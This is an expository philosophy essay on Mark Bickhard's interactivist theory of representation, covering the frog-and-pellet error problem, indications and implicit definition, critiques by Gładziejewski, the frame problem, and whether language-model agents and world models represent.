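# Interactivism: Representation as Anticipating the Outcomes of One's Own Actions

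## What a theory of representation has to explain

Interactivism is a theory of mental representation: of what it takes for something inside an animal, a person or a machine to be about the world outside it. Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, founded it in the early 1970s and has remained its chief developer. The central claim fits into two sentences. A system represents its surroundings by anticipating how its own interactions with them would go. Such an anticipation is true if the interaction would go that way, and false if it would not. (An interaction, here, is an exchange in which the system acts on its environment and its own internal course then depends partly on how the environment responds.)

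Most theories of representation start from a match between an inner state and something in the outside world. The example of a frog shows why someone might want a different starting point.

### A frog, a fly and a pellet

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, a certain pattern of activity occurs in the frog's visual system, and the frog flicks out its tongue and eats the fly. If somebody then tosses a small dark pellet along the same path, the same pattern occurs, and the frog flicks out its tongue and catches the pellet. Philosophers have used frog examples like this for decades. Bickhard's *Interaction and Representation* uses a pebble instead of a pellet.

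It is natural to say that the frog took the pellet for a fly, which implies that the frog represented the pellet as a fly. A representation is a state or process that is about something, and its content is what it represents the world as being like. *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (Bickhard, 1993) defines content as whatever makes a representation of a dog represent a dog, as opposed to something else or nothing at all. Because a representation has content, it can have a truth value, meaning it can be true or false. If that description of the frog is right, the pellet is a case of misrepresentation, because the frog has a representation with a definite content and the world is not like that.

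Whether the natural description is right depends on what the frog's visual system represents as well as on the pellet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Its truth depends on the weather, but also on its being a belief that today is sunny and not, say, that today is hot. If the activity in the frog's visual system has the content "fly here", the pellet makes it false, but if the content is only "small dark thing moving here", the frog was right about the pellet and just didn't get any food. The frog behaves identically in both cases, so counting its errors first requires an account of what fixes the content, preferably one that doesn't depend on which description biologists find convenient.

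The usual account is that an internal state represents whatever it corresponds to. Depending on the author, the correspondence may be causal (flies set off the frog's visual activity), informational (the activity and the presence of flies vary together), lawful, or structural, in the way that the layout of a map matches the layout of a town. This account is close to a default in the sciences of the mind. Bickhard points out in *Interactivism* that every introductory textbook of physiological psychology has several chapters on "sensory encoding". The correlations are real, and a frog whose visual activity was unrelated to flies would starve. Bickhard accepts that the frog needs this sensitivity but denies that it amounts to representation.

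The simple version of the idea cannot explain the frog's mistake about the pellet, because it leaves no room for a representation that exists and is false. A correspondence either holds or does not hold, so it can separate only two cases, and there are three to explain. When a fly passes and the activity occurs, the frog represents a fly correctly. When nothing passes and the activity does not occur, the frog does not represent a fly. When the pellet passes and the activity occurs, the frog represents a fly and is wrong. In this third case the activity does not correspond to a fly, so by the simple theory it does not represent one, and there is nothing to be false. If the activity corresponds to pellets too, since a pellet has just set it off, then its content is "fly or pellet" and the frog is right. Philosophers call this second outcome the disjunction problem.

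This objection counts against the simple version, but other versions have replies. Jerry Fodor, who held that content depends on lawful relations between mental states and things, proposed that mistakes depend on correct uses. A horse on a dark night would never set off someone's representation of a cow unless cows did so too, whereas cows would do so even if horses never did. Ruth Millikan appeals to evolution. On her view, the frog's activity has its content because of what similar activity did for the frog's ancestors, whatever sets it off today. Bickhard's verdicts on these replies do not quite agree with each other. In his *Interactivism* chapter he dismisses a couple of decades of work on the problem as unsuccessful, but in *The Interactivist Model* he grants that Millikan's theory has no conceptual difficulty with error as such, since the past fixes the content independently of what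 is in front of the frog now. That concession seems right. He mostly objects that a theory should also explain error that the system itself can sometimes discover, and the frog has no access to the ancestral history that, on Millikan's view, fixes the content.

### Where the theory came from

Bickhard did not come to this problem from philosophy. According to Bickhard (2016), in *Vita*, his degrees, all from the University of Chicago, are in mathematics, statistics and human development. The last was a doctorate in 1973 with a dissertation called *A Model of Developmental and Psychological Processes*. He taught educational psychology at the University of Texas at Austin until 1990, practising as a psychotherapist for most of that time, and then moved to Lehigh to a chair in cognitive robotics and the philosophy of knowledge. Campbell (2014), in *Giving Naturalism a Chance*, explains the theory's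 name: it treats knowing as a process of interaction between a system and its environment. (Robert Campbell is a long-standing collaborator of Bickhard's, not a neutral witness.)

The dissertation put the idea in terms of abstract machines, and *Inter- and En- activism* (Bickhard, 2016) quotes the original construction. The construction uses two Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite number of internal states, moves between them according to its inputs, and emits an output that depends on its current state. The two machines are connected so that the outputs of each are the inputs of the other. One is called the system and the other its environment, and the system is given a starting state and some final states. In ordinary automata theory, such a machine "recognizes" the input strings that take it from its starting state to a final state. In the coupled pair, the inputs come from changes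 of state in the environment, which the system's own outputs help to cause, so whether the system reaches a final state depends on what kind of environment it is interacting with.

Suppose a system pushes a door and gets back the signal "moves" if the door is unlocked or "stuck" if it is locked. The system ends in one state after pushing an unlocked door and in a different state after pushing a locked one. Passive detection could not tell the two doors apart, because a door returns no signal until it is pushed.

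This construction does not yet include truth or falsity. In 1980 Bickhard added the idea that a system's internal indications of what it could do next amount to anticipations, which can be true or false, and so can constitute representation. In 1983 he and D. Michael Richie moved from abstract machines to the mathematics of dynamic systems, arguing that abstract machines cannot capture timing. From 1993 he also worked on how anything in a purely physical world can count as going well or badly. He looked for the answer in systems, such as flames and living cells, that exist only as long as something keeps them going.

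The theory has since grown a great deal. Bickhard (2025) explains in the preface to *The Whole Person* that his first positions conflicted with standard views in linguistics, psychology and parts of philosophy, and that he chose to rebuild the neighbouring subjects to fit his positions rather than drop them. The book is about 500 pages long and covers language, emotion, personality and ethics, though he describes it as skeletal and expects it to contain errors he has not found. One can accept the account of representation without accepting all of this, but the parts are harder to separate than a short summary suggests.

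Interactivism descends from pragmatism, the tradition of the American philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey, who explained thought through its role in action and the consequences a person can expect from acting. Bickhard calls his own approach "roughly Pragmatic" and traces a line from Peirce through James and the psychologist James Mark Baldwin to Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children's knowledge develops out of what they do with things. The main thing interactivism takes from the pragmatists is its starting point, which is that an animal has to select what to do next from the options open to it. Bickhard looks for representation in the solution to that problem, whereas the textbook account looks for it in the processing of inputs.

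He takes from Piaget the argument that representations cannot be copies of the world, because a mind would already have to know what the world is like to make the copy. He also takes the view that learners construct their knowledge and try it out, since an environment cannot stamp a skill into a passive mind as a ring stamps wax. He adapts Piaget's account of how a child comes to represent a solid object such as a toy block. But his model, he says, differs from Piaget's in important respects.

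James Gibson, the psychologist of perception, held that animals perceive what their surroundings offer them for action, which sounds much like Bickhard's view. But Lundh (2025) notes in *Book review* that Gibson concluded psychology could do without mental representation altogether, while Bickhard, who raises similar objections to the traditional models, kept the notion and rebuilt it. Interactivism therefore still has to explain truth and error, which Gibson could decline to do.

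### Language models, agents and world models

Early work on interactivism included machines. The 1993 paper offers a framework for understanding genuine representation in people and for building machines that have it. *Interactivism in artificial intelligence (AI) and intelligent robotics* (Stojanov, Trajkovski and Kulakov, 2006) surveyed applications of the model in both fields. By 2014 the emphasis had shifted toward living organisms and away from artificial systems, which Campbell lists among the theory's more recent features. Meanwhile, engineers have built systems that bear on whether machines can have genuine representation in a way older systems did not.

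A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting a fragment of text, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. On its own, it only produces text. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop, where it issues an action, reads the result and continues. Most of its actions are tool calls, which are structured requests that outside software executes, returning the results to the model as text or other data. For example, if a programmer asks an agent to repair a faulty program, the model might ask to run the program's tests. The software runs them and returns a report that two have failed. The model then asks to change a line of code and to run the tests again.

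Engineers use the word "agent" in this way, but their usage doesn't settle whether a system is an agent in the philosophical sense. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) treats it as an open question whether language models like ChatGPT are agents at all, and addresses it by examining in detail how the systems work.

World models come from a different branch of the field, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Some of these programs also learn a world model, a component that predicts what their actions will do. Given the present state s and an action a, it returns an estimate of the next state, ŝ′ = f(s, a). A program with a good f can test several actions in the model before acting, and choose the one with the best predicted result. After the program acts, the training procedure uses the difference between the actual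 next state, s′, and the predicted one, ŝ′, to correct f.

This looks like a case of representation under Bickhard's theory. The program predicts what will follow from its own action, the prediction can be wrong, and the error has effects inside the program without an observer having to point it out. An image classifier has none of these features, since it sorts pictures into kinds and acts on nothing. Bickhard's published criticism of neural networks is aimed at systems of that sort. He argues that a trained net sorts its inputs into classes, which is useful for setting up representations but is not itself representing. Even if this argument is correct, it does not settle whether a network that predicts the results of its actions represents anything.

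The resemblance is looser for language-model agents. The underlying model learned to predict text, most of it written by people about what other people did. When the agent in the example changes a line of code, it may or may not have an internal expectation that the tests will now pass, and it may or may not register a reported failure as contradicting that expectation. Reading its output will not settle this, since a model can write "this should work" without having any such expectation.

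According to the notes for a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021), an anticipated interaction is true if carrying it out helps the organism maintain itself. This is a stronger condition than the one in the two sentences above, which is only that the interaction would go as anticipated. A world model that correctly predicts the next position of a simulated car meets the weaker condition, or comes close, but its success doesn't help keep the program in existence. Whether such systems have representations therefore depends a good deal on whether survival is part of the definition of representation or only part of the explanation of how animals came to have it.

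## From triggered action to anticipated interaction

The simplest organism in Bickhard's account is a bacterium. He takes the example from Donald Campbell (not the Robert Campbell mentioned earlier), an American psychologist who treated knowledge as a product of evolution. The bacterium lives in water that contains more sugar in some places than in others. It keeps swimming if it is heading toward more sugar, but if it is heading toward less, it tumbles briefly and swims off in whatever direction it happens to face. By repeating this enough times, it reaches the sugar.

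The bacterium has nothing to decide, because each condition it detects triggers one activity. Bickhard still finds a rudimentary kind of representation here, which he calls minimal representing. He thinks the bacterium represents something when it starts the activity, and that detecting the gradient represents nothing on its own. Swimming feeds a bacterium only in certain surroundings, and whether it is in them becomes clear only after it starts. So by starting to swim, the bacterium treats its surroundings as ones in which swimming will work, much as a person who leans on a railing treats it as solid. This assumption is not explicit anywhere inside the bacterium, but it can still be wrong. If an experimenter replaces the sugar with a substance that sets off the same receptors but has no food value, the bacterium still swims up the gradient. Its receptors are working normally, but swimming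 won't feed it.

Fodor held that paramecia, which are single cells, have no mental representations, because they respond selectively to features of their surroundings but draw no inferences. Bickhard replied in 1993 with a dilemma. If such selective responses produce representations, then paramecia have them even without drawing inferences. If they don't, then Fodor's account of human perception has a problem, because he thinks perception starts from responses of the same sort.

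Bickhard's texts differ on whether the bacterium represents anything. *The Interactivist Model* counts its swimming as minimal representing, but in *Interactivism* Bickhard says that representation originates in indications of what the organism could do, and a bacterium whose actions are triggered does not need such indications. The stricter view is easier to defend, because nothing in the bacterium (as described) would register that its swimming in the fake gradient had gone wrong.

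### The frog's options

A frog beside a pond might have one fly to its left, another to its right and a worm in front of it. Under the rule "if something small and dark moves, flick the tongue at it", the frog should flick its tongue at all three, but it can only flick at one at a time. Bickhard sometimes adds the shadow of a hawk, which calls for jumping into the water. Other animals face the same problem. In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, Bickhard points out that an animal can usually walk in many directions from where it stands, so what it has detected doesn't settle what it will do.

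A trigger combines detecting and acting. The frog has to separate them, so it needs a running account of what it could do in its current situation and a way to choose. The account is made up of indications. An indication functionally sets up, inside the system, the possibility that a certain interaction would have a certain outcome in that situation, but it does not start the interaction. A frog could have three tongue flicks and a jump indicated at once and make only the jump. It can use the indicated outcomes to choose. In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard suggests selecting the interaction whose indicated outcomes have the highest priority relative to the system's current set-points, the internal values it works to maintain. A hungry frog would usually go for a fly, but would go for the water if a hawk were nearby.

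A ranked list of triggers would also work if the list were short, with hawk ranked above fly and near fly above far fly. But the best action also depends on how hungry the frog is, how warm it is, whether it has just eaten something foul, and so on. With a separate trigger for every combination, ten yes-or-no conditions require 1,024 triggers. A system that indicates its options and then chooses among them can handle each condition separately. This doesn't prove that real frogs work this way. Bickhard uses the frog as an illustration and doesn't rest his case on experiments with it.

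Indications have two features that triggers lack or hardly need. They branch, as when one situation supports four indicated interactions, and they are conditional. A frog's nervous system is organized so that *if* looking to the left produced a particular internal result, the frog would set up an indication of a tongue flick to the left. This is true of the frog even when no insect is nearby. Similarly, a vending machine would release a chocolate bar if someone put in a coin, and this is true even when nobody does. So a description of the frog has to include the indications it would set up as well as those now active.

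Conditional indications can follow on from one another. In *Robots and Representations* the pattern is that interaction A may have outcome Q, and if the system carries out A and gets Q, then interaction B becomes possible, with possible outcome R. Bickhard's everyday example is getting a drink from the refrigerator, which requires opening the door first. Someone on the sofa cannot reach the drink now, but the drink already figures among the things they could get to from here. (Long chains of this kind form the webs from which Bickhard builds representations of objects.)

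### What the frog anticipates

In Bickhard's sense, the frog anticipates a range of ways in which its own internal processes could go, roughly the run of signals from tongue, jaw and throat that follows a successful flick. Interactivists use "outcome" to mean the internal state in which an interaction leaves the system. The fly's being in the mouth is the external state of affairs that helps to bring about that internal state. It would be natural to say that the frog anticipates having a fly in its mouth, but that describes the situation from outside.

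A little notation makes the difference easier to see. Let r(I, e) be the internal state in which interaction I leaves the system when it takes place in environment e. An indication pairs I with a set of internal states, O. It holds in e if

r(I, e) ∈ O,

and it fails if the interaction ends in some state outside O or never ends at all. The environment e helps to determine which state results, but the system itself needs only I and O. It needs no description of e, and no picture of a fly.

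O is a set because no two successful tongue flicks feel exactly alike, and the frog has to be ready for all of them. O must also exclude some outcomes, because if it contained every state in which a tongue flick could end, the indication would rule out only a flick that never finished. The notation covers only the end of the interaction. Bickhard also includes its course, so an interaction can go wrong halfway through by leaving the range for which the system is prepared.

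Bickhard's practical reason for keeping outcomes internal is that the system has access to both the state it indicated and the state it reached, so it can compare them. To check an outcome in the world, it would first have to find out what had happened there, which requires representation. He also gives a logical reason in *Robots and Representations*. If outcomes were external, the system would have to represent them to use them in choosing, which would make the account of representation circular.

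### The circularity objection

Moving the outcomes inside doesn't get rid of the circle by itself. An objector can put the point in three steps:

1. A system can anticipate something only if it represents that thing.
2. Interactivism explains a system's representing its surroundings by its anticipating how its interactions would go.
3. So interactivism explains representation by means of something that already requires representation.

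This argument applies whether the frog anticipates a fly or a state of its own throat. If the frog has to represent the future state of its throat, the theory depends on a representation it has not explained.

The first premise is plausible. An astronomer anticipates an eclipse by calculating from a model of the sun, earth and moon. Schomaker (2004) states the premise without restriction, claiming that all forms of anticipation require some representation as the computational basis for predicting future states of a system. Schomaker's example is the jumping spider, whose pursuit of prey seems to need more than simple reactions.

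Bickhard raises the problem himself and answers it using pointers from computing. A pointer is a stored memory address, and a program can follow it to run the code that begins there. Suppose a robot has a subroutine that carries out a certain interaction. The robot can indicate the interaction with just a pointer to the subroutine, and the outcomes with just pointers to the final states concerned, for instance to a memory location that will contain a 1 if the robot gets into one of those states. Bickhard says that none of these pointers is a representation or requires one. The machine needs no notion of reference to use one, even though programmers say that a pointer "refers to" a routine. Following the address moves execution to the routine, much as setting a railway switch sends a train down a particular line.

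A pointer to a memory location isn't enough to make the 1 an *expected* result. Something also has to check the location when the subroutine finishes and behave differently if the 1 is missing. The robot is then ready for one result and unready for others, and every part of the arrangement is an ordinary causal mechanism. Bickhard warns that the computer analogy is limiting and in some respects misleading. One limit is that a computer's formal description lists steps without specifying how long each one takes, while a tongue that arrives half a second late catches nothing. The analogy still shows that readiness can exist without prior representation, which is its only purpose here.

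So the first premise is false if "anticipate" covers this sort of readiness. The objector can fairly reply that the word has changed its meaning. The astronomer anticipates the eclipse in a rich sense that requires representation, whereas the robot anticipates its 1 only in a thin sense that doesn't. The thin sense avoids the circularity, but Bickhard then needs a reason to count thin anticipation as representation at all. Most of the real disagreement is about this point, which a couple of very simple systems help to illustrate.

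### A thermostat and a reflex

In his 1993 paper, Bickhard describes a minimal system somewhat like a thermostat. A subsystem interacts with the environment and ends in state A or state B. The larger system has a goal and two strategies for reaching it. State A activates the first strategy, and state B activates the second. Activating the first strategy in state A amounts to a claim that this strategy works in A-type environments. If the strategy runs and reaches none of its final states, that is a counterexample to the claim.

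A household thermostat sorts rooms into too cold and warm enough, and switches the furnace on or off. Heating the room works only if the furnace has fuel and the windows are closed. The thermostat's error signal is only the gap between the actual temperature and the set temperature. This gap exists before the furnace starts and involves no expectation that the furnace will warm the room. If the fuel has run out, the thermostat goes on calling for heat indefinitely. Nothing in it distinguishes heating that will never work from heating that is slow, so it is hard to see how this could be a failure *for the thermostat*. A generous reader might still count it as a detected failure, because Bickhard lists an infinite loop among the ways a strategy can fail.

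The controller that lights a gas furnace is a better candidate. It opens the gas valve, makes a spark, and waits a few seconds for a signal from a flame sensor. If the signal doesn't come, it closes the valve and tries again, and after several failures it shuts itself down. The interaction is lighting the gas, the indicated internal outcome is the flame signal, and the device changes what it does if that outcome fails to appear. The controller therefore meets the anticipation condition, which requires a system to set up expectations about its own interactions and be able to detect when they are violated. If that condition is enough for representation, the controller represents, in a very rudimentary way, that this is a situation in which gas will light. *Robots and Representations* seems to accept this sort of result, since it says that pointers to a subsystem and its final states suffice.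 *The Interactivist Model* would not, because it limits minimal representing to systems whose activities help keep them in existence.

The broad and narrow readings differ on whether a reflex can be false. When a doctor taps below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches and the leg kicks. Bickhard says in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* that triggering any interaction presupposes that the interaction suits current conditions. The stretch usually means that the knee is giving way, and straightening the leg suits that condition. When the doctor's hammer causes the stretch, the knee isn't giving way, so the reflex is false on the broad reading. It seems odd to call a reflex false. The narrower reading avoids this because the reflex involves no alternatives and sets up no outcome, so there is no indication to be false.

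The frog may itself be closer to a knee-jerk reflex than Bickhard would like. *Representation and Rationality* includes a passage from Fodor saying that people can recover from their mistakes, whereas frogs have no way of telling flies from pellets. If a frog's internal processes continue in the same way after a pellet as after a fly, the frog cannot register the difference, and it is a poor example of the theory for this kind of error.

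### Whether this makes representation too cheap

Gładziejewski makes the fullest version of the complaint in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, using a test from the philosopher William Ramsey. Under this test, anyone who calls something a representation should be able to show that it does a job recognizable as representing. The firing pin of a gun fails. It moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and the gun works because it does, but nobody thinks the pin represents that the trigger has been pulled.

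Gładziejewski argues that indications fail too. An indication arises before an action and can lead to it, and the action succeeds only under certain conditions. Bickhard says that the indication represents those conditions. Gładziejewski argues that this last step adds nothing, because one could say everything in terms of actions and the conditions they need to succeed. He gives the example of a frog snapping at a pellet. A frog's food usually has a certain size, color and way of moving, and anything with those features triggers the frog's reflex. He grants that the reflex may depend on there being no hawk's shadow around, but argues that it would still be a causal link.

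Gładziejewski also offers a counterexample, a simulated agent that the cognitive scientist Randall Beer described in 2003. A small neural network, produced by artificial evolution, moves the agent left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Beer found no circle detector, diamond detector or model of the surroundings in the network, and concluded that it contains no representations. Yet patterns of activity in the network compete to produce catching or avoiding, either action can fail, and the "decision" forms and dissolves repeatedly before the agent settles on an action. Gładziejewski thinks this satisfies Bickhard's criteria for representation, which would make those criteria too liberal.

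The counterexample works against a loose version of interactivism, in which an indication is any internal state that makes an action available. Gładziejewski mentions in a footnote that Bickhard sometimes requires the system to indicate the interaction's internal outcomes as well. The agent probably doesn't meet that stricter requirement. Nothing in Gładziejewski's description suggests that the agent prepares for a particular result of catching a circle, or that it changes internally when it catches a diamond by mistake.

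Gładziejewski answers the stricter version by arguing that a system that detects failure has detected only a practical error, unless a representation was already guiding the action. This answer is less convincing. Suppose two furnace controllers both open the valve and make a spark when the gas supply is off. One waits for a flame signal and shuts the valve when none comes, while the other doesn't wait for a signal and leaves the valve open. Both perform the same action, with the same success conditions. Explaining why they behave differently afterward requires mentioning the outcome that only the first controller indicated. The indicated outcome therefore explains something that actions and their success conditions don't explain by themselves, even if a critic refuses to call it representation.

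Bickhard responds differently to the charge of triviality. In 1993, under the heading "Trivial is Good", he argued that representation would have been unlikely to evolve if it had no trivial form, because evolution needs something simple to start from. He added that the trivial form becomes important once failure triggers a further process, such as trying new ways of acting until one works. The evolutionary argument is a good answer to someone who thinks furnace controllers are not worth considering, but it does little to answer Gładziejewski, who could agree that representation evolved from something simple and still deny that the simple thing was already representation.

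Gładziejewski would set a stricter condition for representation. He imagines three people crossing a strange city, one led by a local, one following a trail of red balls and one using a map. Only the third uses a representation, because only her success depends on a structural similarity between what guides her and the streets. A pointer and a flame signal have no such similarity to anything. An interactivist can agree that the map is a representation and still ask how the traveler would find out that it was wrong. Presumably she would turn a corner expecting a bridge and see that there was none.

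## What an anticipation says about the world

A frog's indication, as described so far, consists of an interaction and a set of the frog's own internal states, neither of which lies outside the frog. But if the indication represents anything, it must be about the frog's surroundings, and it must be true of some possible surroundings and false of others. Bickhard explains how this is possible with an idea from the foundations of geometry.

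### Axioms and what satisfies them

An explicit definition gives a phrase that can replace the word it defines, as "unmarried man" can replace "bachelor". Euclid tried to define a point in this way, as that which has no part. In 1899 the German mathematician David Hilbert published axioms for geometry that leave "point", "line" and "between" without any such phrase. In Hilbert's system, anything can count as points and lines if it stands in the relations that the axioms state. Here are three axioms of this kind, slightly simplified:

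1. For any two points, exactly one line passes through both.
2. Every line passes through at least two points.
3. There are at least three points that do not all lie on one line.

The points and lines of an ideal flat surface satisfy these axioms. Three villages with a separate road joining each pair also satisfy them, if "point" means village and "line" means road. Logicians call an arrangement that makes the axioms true a model of them, and say the axioms implicitly define the class of their models.

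We can add a fourth axiom: given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line passes through that point without meeting the given line. The three villages are then no longer a model of the axioms, because both roads out of the third village meet the road between the other two. Four villages with a road between each pair are a model, provided that roads meet only at villages. The fourth axiom makes the class of models smaller, although none of the axioms describes a village.

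The German logician Gottlob Frege rejected this as a way to define anything. According to *Implicit Definition as Unifying Logic of Mental Representation* (Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu, 2023), Frege thought a proper definition of "point" must settle whether his pocket watch is one. He was right that Hilbert's axioms don't settle this, since the watch could be a point in one model and not in another. But the same feature makes implicit definition attractive to Bickhard, because a simple organism may also be unable to single out particular objects.

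Beth's theorem is another reason for neglecting implicit definition. It applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". If a set of axioms leaves only one possible meaning for a term once the meanings of the other terms are fixed, one can derive an explicit definition of that term. Implicit definition then seems to offer nothing new. Bickhard replies that this equivalence between implicit and explicit definition fails for some other combinations of logics and models. A simpler reply is that the theorem applies only to definitions that leave one candidate, such as "c is a perfect number less than 10", which leaves only 6. Bickhard needs definitions that leave many candidates, as Hilbert's axioms do for "point".

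### From axioms to interactions

Bickhard's extension puts an interaction in the place of the axioms and environments in the place of the models. As before, r(I, e) is the internal state in which interaction I leaves the system in environment e, and O is the set of indicated outcomes. For a set of axioms T, the two definitions look like this:

Models(T) = {M : every axiom in T is true in M}

Environments(I, O) = {e : r(I, e) ∈ O}

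The second class contains every environment in which the interaction would go as indicated. The content of the indication is that the present environment belongs to this class.

An environment belongs to the class because certain conditions hold there. A tongue flick, for example, needs something to catch within reach and nothing in the way. Bickhard uses the term "dynamic presuppositions" for the conditions that must hold for an interaction to go as indicated, whether or not the system explicitly represents them. The word "presupposition" comes from the study of language. Someone who says that the king of France is bald presupposes that France has a king, and so does someone who says that he is not bald. Bickhard uses this example in *Levels of Representationality* to introduce the idea that activities have presuppositions too. A household thermostat, for instance, presupposes that the furnace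 has fuel and that the temperature won't swing back and forth too quickly for the switch to follow. Nobody would find either condition by taking the thermostat apart, because both are facts about how the device and its surroundings fit together.

Usually more than one set of conditions would let an action succeed. A frog's tongue flick might succeed because there is a fly on the left and the frog is facing left, or because there is a moth straight ahead. Bickhard therefore says that an indication presupposes that *some* sufficient set of conditions holds, without specifying which.

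### A fly behind glass

The frog has to look before it can usefully indicate a tongue flick. Suppose that a look always leaves the frog in internal state A or B, and that A sets up an indication of a tongue flick, Q, while B does not. Suppose also that the frog can be in one of three environments. In e1, a fly is moving within reach. In e2, a fly is moving at the same distance, but behind a clean pane of glass. In e3, a fly is sitting still within reach, and the frog doesn't pick it out when it looks, because frogs mostly ignore prey that does not move.

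| | e1: moving fly | e2: moving fly behind glass | e3: motionless fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look ends in | A | A | B |
| Flick Q would succeed | yes | no | yes |
| Frog indicates Q | yes | yes | no |
| Indication is | true | false | absent |

State A groups e1 with e2. Bickhard calls this sorting of environments contact. The content of "Q is possible" is that the frog is in an environment where Q would succeed, either e1 or e3. The contact class is therefore {e1, e2} and the content class is {e1, e3}, so the indication that A sets up is true in e1 and false in e2.

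Bickhard thinks that correspondence theories treat these two classes as one. The distinction matters in e2, where a real fly is behind glass and causes state A in the same way as the fly in e1. If A meant "fly here", the frog would be right, but on Bickhard's account it is wrong because its tongue would hit the glass.

On this view, contact alone represents nothing, because it cannot be mistaken. If the frog's look ends in state A, the environment is by definition an A-type environment. Bickhard grants that a final state implicitly defines the class of environments that would produce it, but this does not make the state a representation. The state gains content when the frog treats an A-type environment as one where a tongue flick would succeed. The flick could fail in an A-type environment, so the frog can be wrong.

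The example also separates a single indication from the frog's general habit of setting up Q whenever it gets A. That habit would be completely reliable only if {e1, e3} included every environment in {e1, e2}, but it leaves out e2. Bickhard says in *Why Children Don't have to Solve the Frame Problems* that an indication that has not failed may still be "false in its full scope", since it might not always hold. It seems clearer to say that the indication in e1 is true and the habit behind it is imperfect.

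How often is the frog right? Suppose that out of 100 encounters, 60 are of type e1, 15 of type e2 and 25 of type e3. The frog indicates a flick in 75 of them, and the indication is true in 60:

P(true | A) = 60 / (60 + 15) = 0.80

The frog is therefore right 80 percent of the time when it indicates a flick. The 25 motionless flies don't count against this figure, because the frog has no indication about them that could be false. But the frog does miss those meals, so it indicates only 60 of the 85 flicks that would succeed, or about 71 percent.

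People miss opportunities in the same way. Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu describes a hotel guest who always scans his room card before pressing a button in the elevator. He needs the card to reach his own floor, but not to reach the first six. Scanning always works, so he never gets an error that would show him he could have skipped it. He correctly anticipates that scanning and then pressing a button will work, but he doesn't anticipate that pressing the button alone would take him to any of the first six floors.

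If somebody moves the frog to a greenhouse, the numbers might change to 20, 55 and 25. The frog's indications are then true in only 20 of 75 cases, or about 27 percent. But A still sorts environments the same way, and Q would still succeed in the same ones, so neither contact nor content has changed. A theory that identified content with whatever usually accompanies A would imply that the move had changed what the frog's representation means.

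Contact and content can also change independently. If the frog learned to notice reflections, so that only e1 produced A, its indications would always be true in this small world, but their content would stay the same. If an injury shortened the frog's tongue, the frog would still sort environments the same way, but a flick would succeed in fewer of them, so the content would change.

### Unbounded content and the frame problem

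The frog has no internal list of the conditions for a successful tongue flick. Such a list might start with an insect within reach, no glass or net in the way, no glue on the tongue, and no sudden gust of wind, but it would have no obvious end. Bickhard therefore calls content unbounded, meaning that nothing sets an upper limit on the conditions in advance. He doesn't claim that content is infinite, since whether the conditions are finite in number may depend on the notation used to list them.

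Bickhard thinks the same is true of people. A man who is cautious around women acts as though they were dangerous, but may sincerely deny believing that they are. Observers tend to attribute an unconscious belief to him. On Bickhard's account, the man's caution would be appropriate if women were dangerous, so his behavior presupposes that they are. He doesn't need an explicit statement of this in his mind, even an unconscious one.

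This is the basis of Bickhard's claim about the frame problem. The problem began in artificial intelligence in the late 1960s, with programs that used logic to work out the effects of actions. A statement that moving a book changes its location doesn't imply that its color stays the same, so a programmer had to add a statement about that too. With 50 possible actions and 200 properties, a program could need close to 10,000 such statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* reports that this technical problem is largely solved, and that discussion has moved to a wider version that philosophers developed from it. Bickhard is concerned with the wider version. For example, he believes that a book won't change color if he carries it into the next room, unless there is a shower of paint on the way, unless he has an umbrella, and so on. It is hard to see how anyone could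 learn, store and use all these beliefs.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have an unbounded number of beliefs of this kind.
2. Encodings are explicit, so a mind made of encodings needs at least one element for each thing it represents.
3. A finite brain cannot store or process an unbounded number of elements.
4. So encodings cannot account for these beliefs.

An indication avoids the difficulty because its content covers all the conditions for its success at once. An indication that the book can be carried next door already presupposes that there is no paint shower, without taking extra memory to store that condition.

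The argument is weaker than Bickhard suggests, because explicit representations can be combined. A calculator stores a few rules and can add numbers that nobody has added before. Someone who knows that the moon is made of rock can work out that it isn't made of caviar, even if they have never wondered about it. A mind made of encodings therefore wouldn't need a separate stored element for every belief. It would still have to work out the right consequences at the right time without going through all the others, which is the harder part of the wider frame problem.

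Implicit content solves the problem of storage, but interactivism doesn't obviously do better on the problem of relevance. Suppose someone is about to pick up the book and notices a wire running from it to a box under the table. Their indication that the book can be moved safely already presupposed that there was no bomb, but that doesn't help them connect the wire with the danger. Something has to withdraw that indication while leaving alone thousands of others that the wire doesn't affect. Bickhard calls the process that keeps indications up to date "apperception", and he allows what one outcome indicates to depend on the outcomes of other interactions. This describes what the updating has to achieve, but not how a brain could do it quickly enough.

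Bickhard also argues that neural networks have the same problem as older programs. A network may put an unbounded range of inputs into one category, but its trainer chose the category, and Bickhard regards the category as explicit. He was writing about the pattern classifiers of the 1980s and 1990s. Today's language models easily answer new questions about books and paint showers, so if his claim implies that networks cannot handle unbounded common sense in practice, it is wrong. His separate argument that sorting inputs is not representing could still be right.

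### Whether the content is about flies

A frog's tongue flick would succeed with a fly, a moth, a beetle or a piece of meat dangling from a thread. The content of its indication therefore seems to be "fly or moth or beetle or dangling meat or ...", which looks like the disjunction problem again.

In *Levels of Representationality*, Bickhard answers that the frog represents its situation as one for tongue-flicking and eating, not as one containing a fly. This content looks like a long disjunction only if we sort the frog's food by species. The word "edible" also covers many species without being ambiguous. More importantly, a fly behind glass triggers the frog's indication but makes it false, because the frog can't eat the fly, so the disjunction problem does not return.

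A related difficulty concerns the chain of causes behind a perception. When somebody sees a table, their brain activity has causal links to their retina, the light, the table a moment ago and the factory that made it. Bickhard follows the chain back to the Big Bang and asks which link the activity is supposed to represent. His own theory doesn't require choosing one. He argues that at least one of these correspondences must make the indication useful, but none of them supplies its content. If a person's visual activity indicates that they can walk on a surface, it matters only whether they could, not which earlier link in the chain the activity corresponds to.

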